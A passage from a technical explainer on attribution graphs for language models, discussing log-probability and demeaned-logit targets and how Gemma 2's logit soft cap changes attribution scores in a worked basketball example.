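$$\frac{\gamma \odot \big(u_y - \sum_k p_k u_k\big)}{\rho}$$

and the target is $z_y - \sum_k p_k z_k$ with constant weights $p_k$. This target is linear in the final state, and its coefficients sum to zero, so it satisfies both of the mathematical requirements above. The edges also add up exactly. In the original basketball example, the four log-probability scores sum to 0.276, which is the gap between basketball's logit of 12 and the probability-weighted average logit of 11.724.

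So linearity alone doesn't rule out a target based on the log-probability. But the frozen gradient describes only small changes, so it would still undervalue C. It also differs from prompt to prompt, so edges in two graphs would measure basketball's lead over two different mixtures of rivals. The frozen gradient is better suited to finding which small changes would affect a prediction than to describing how the model produced it.

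The same applies to other nonlinear functions, and edges computed from their gradients generally don't sum to the function's value.

A graph with several custom targets also needs a weight for each one before pruning. Probabilities are the natural weights for single tokens, but a logit difference has no probability. With only one target, the weight has no effect on the influence shares.

Methods published in 2026 use different targets. *Every Component Is a Lookup* attributes the demeaned logit, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* attributes logits, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* decomposes the margin between two labels. All three targets are linear in the logits, so attribution scores can add up exactly to the target when the rest of the method allows it.

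### Logit capping in Gemma 2

The quick-start example in the *circuit-tracer* documentation uses the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Gemma 2 applies the soft cap described earlier for Gemma-4 to each logit before the softmax. We write $\tilde z_k$ for the capped value of $z_k$.

If the output vectors come directly from the unembedding, the edges explain the logits before the cap. They are still linear and sum to the demeaned uncapped logit, but adding the same constant to every uncapped logit changes the probabilities. The cap's slope is $1-(\tilde z_k/30)^2$, which is 0.89 for a capped logit of 10, 0.56 for 20 and 0.31 for 25, so raising large logits by the same amount narrows the gaps between their capped values.

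If we treat the logits in the original basketball example as values before the cap, the logits with U go from 12, 10 and 6 to 11.40, 9.65 and 5.92 after it, and basketball has a probability of 0.843. Without U, the logits go from 6, 4 and 0 to 5.92, 3.98 and 0, and the probability is 0.869. U now makes basketball less likely, but U's demeaned score before the cap is still 0.

Subtracting the mean after the cap corrects the sign of U's score. Multiplying each contribution by the cap's slope at its token makes U's contributions 5.13 to basketball, 5.38 to football and 5.77 to each unrelated word. The average is 5.56, so U's demeaned score for basketball is −0.43. However, the edges no longer sum to the demeaned capped logit.

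Treating the cap like the normalisation restores the exact sum. This means replacing the slope with the ratio $\tilde z_k/z_k$ from the original run, or 1 at a logit of zero, and holding it fixed. Each token's contributions then sum to its capped logit, and subtracting the mean works as before. U now scores −0.15. The sign is still correct, but the score is smaller because the ratio averages the cap's slope from zero to the current logit, while the derivative uses only the slope at that logit.
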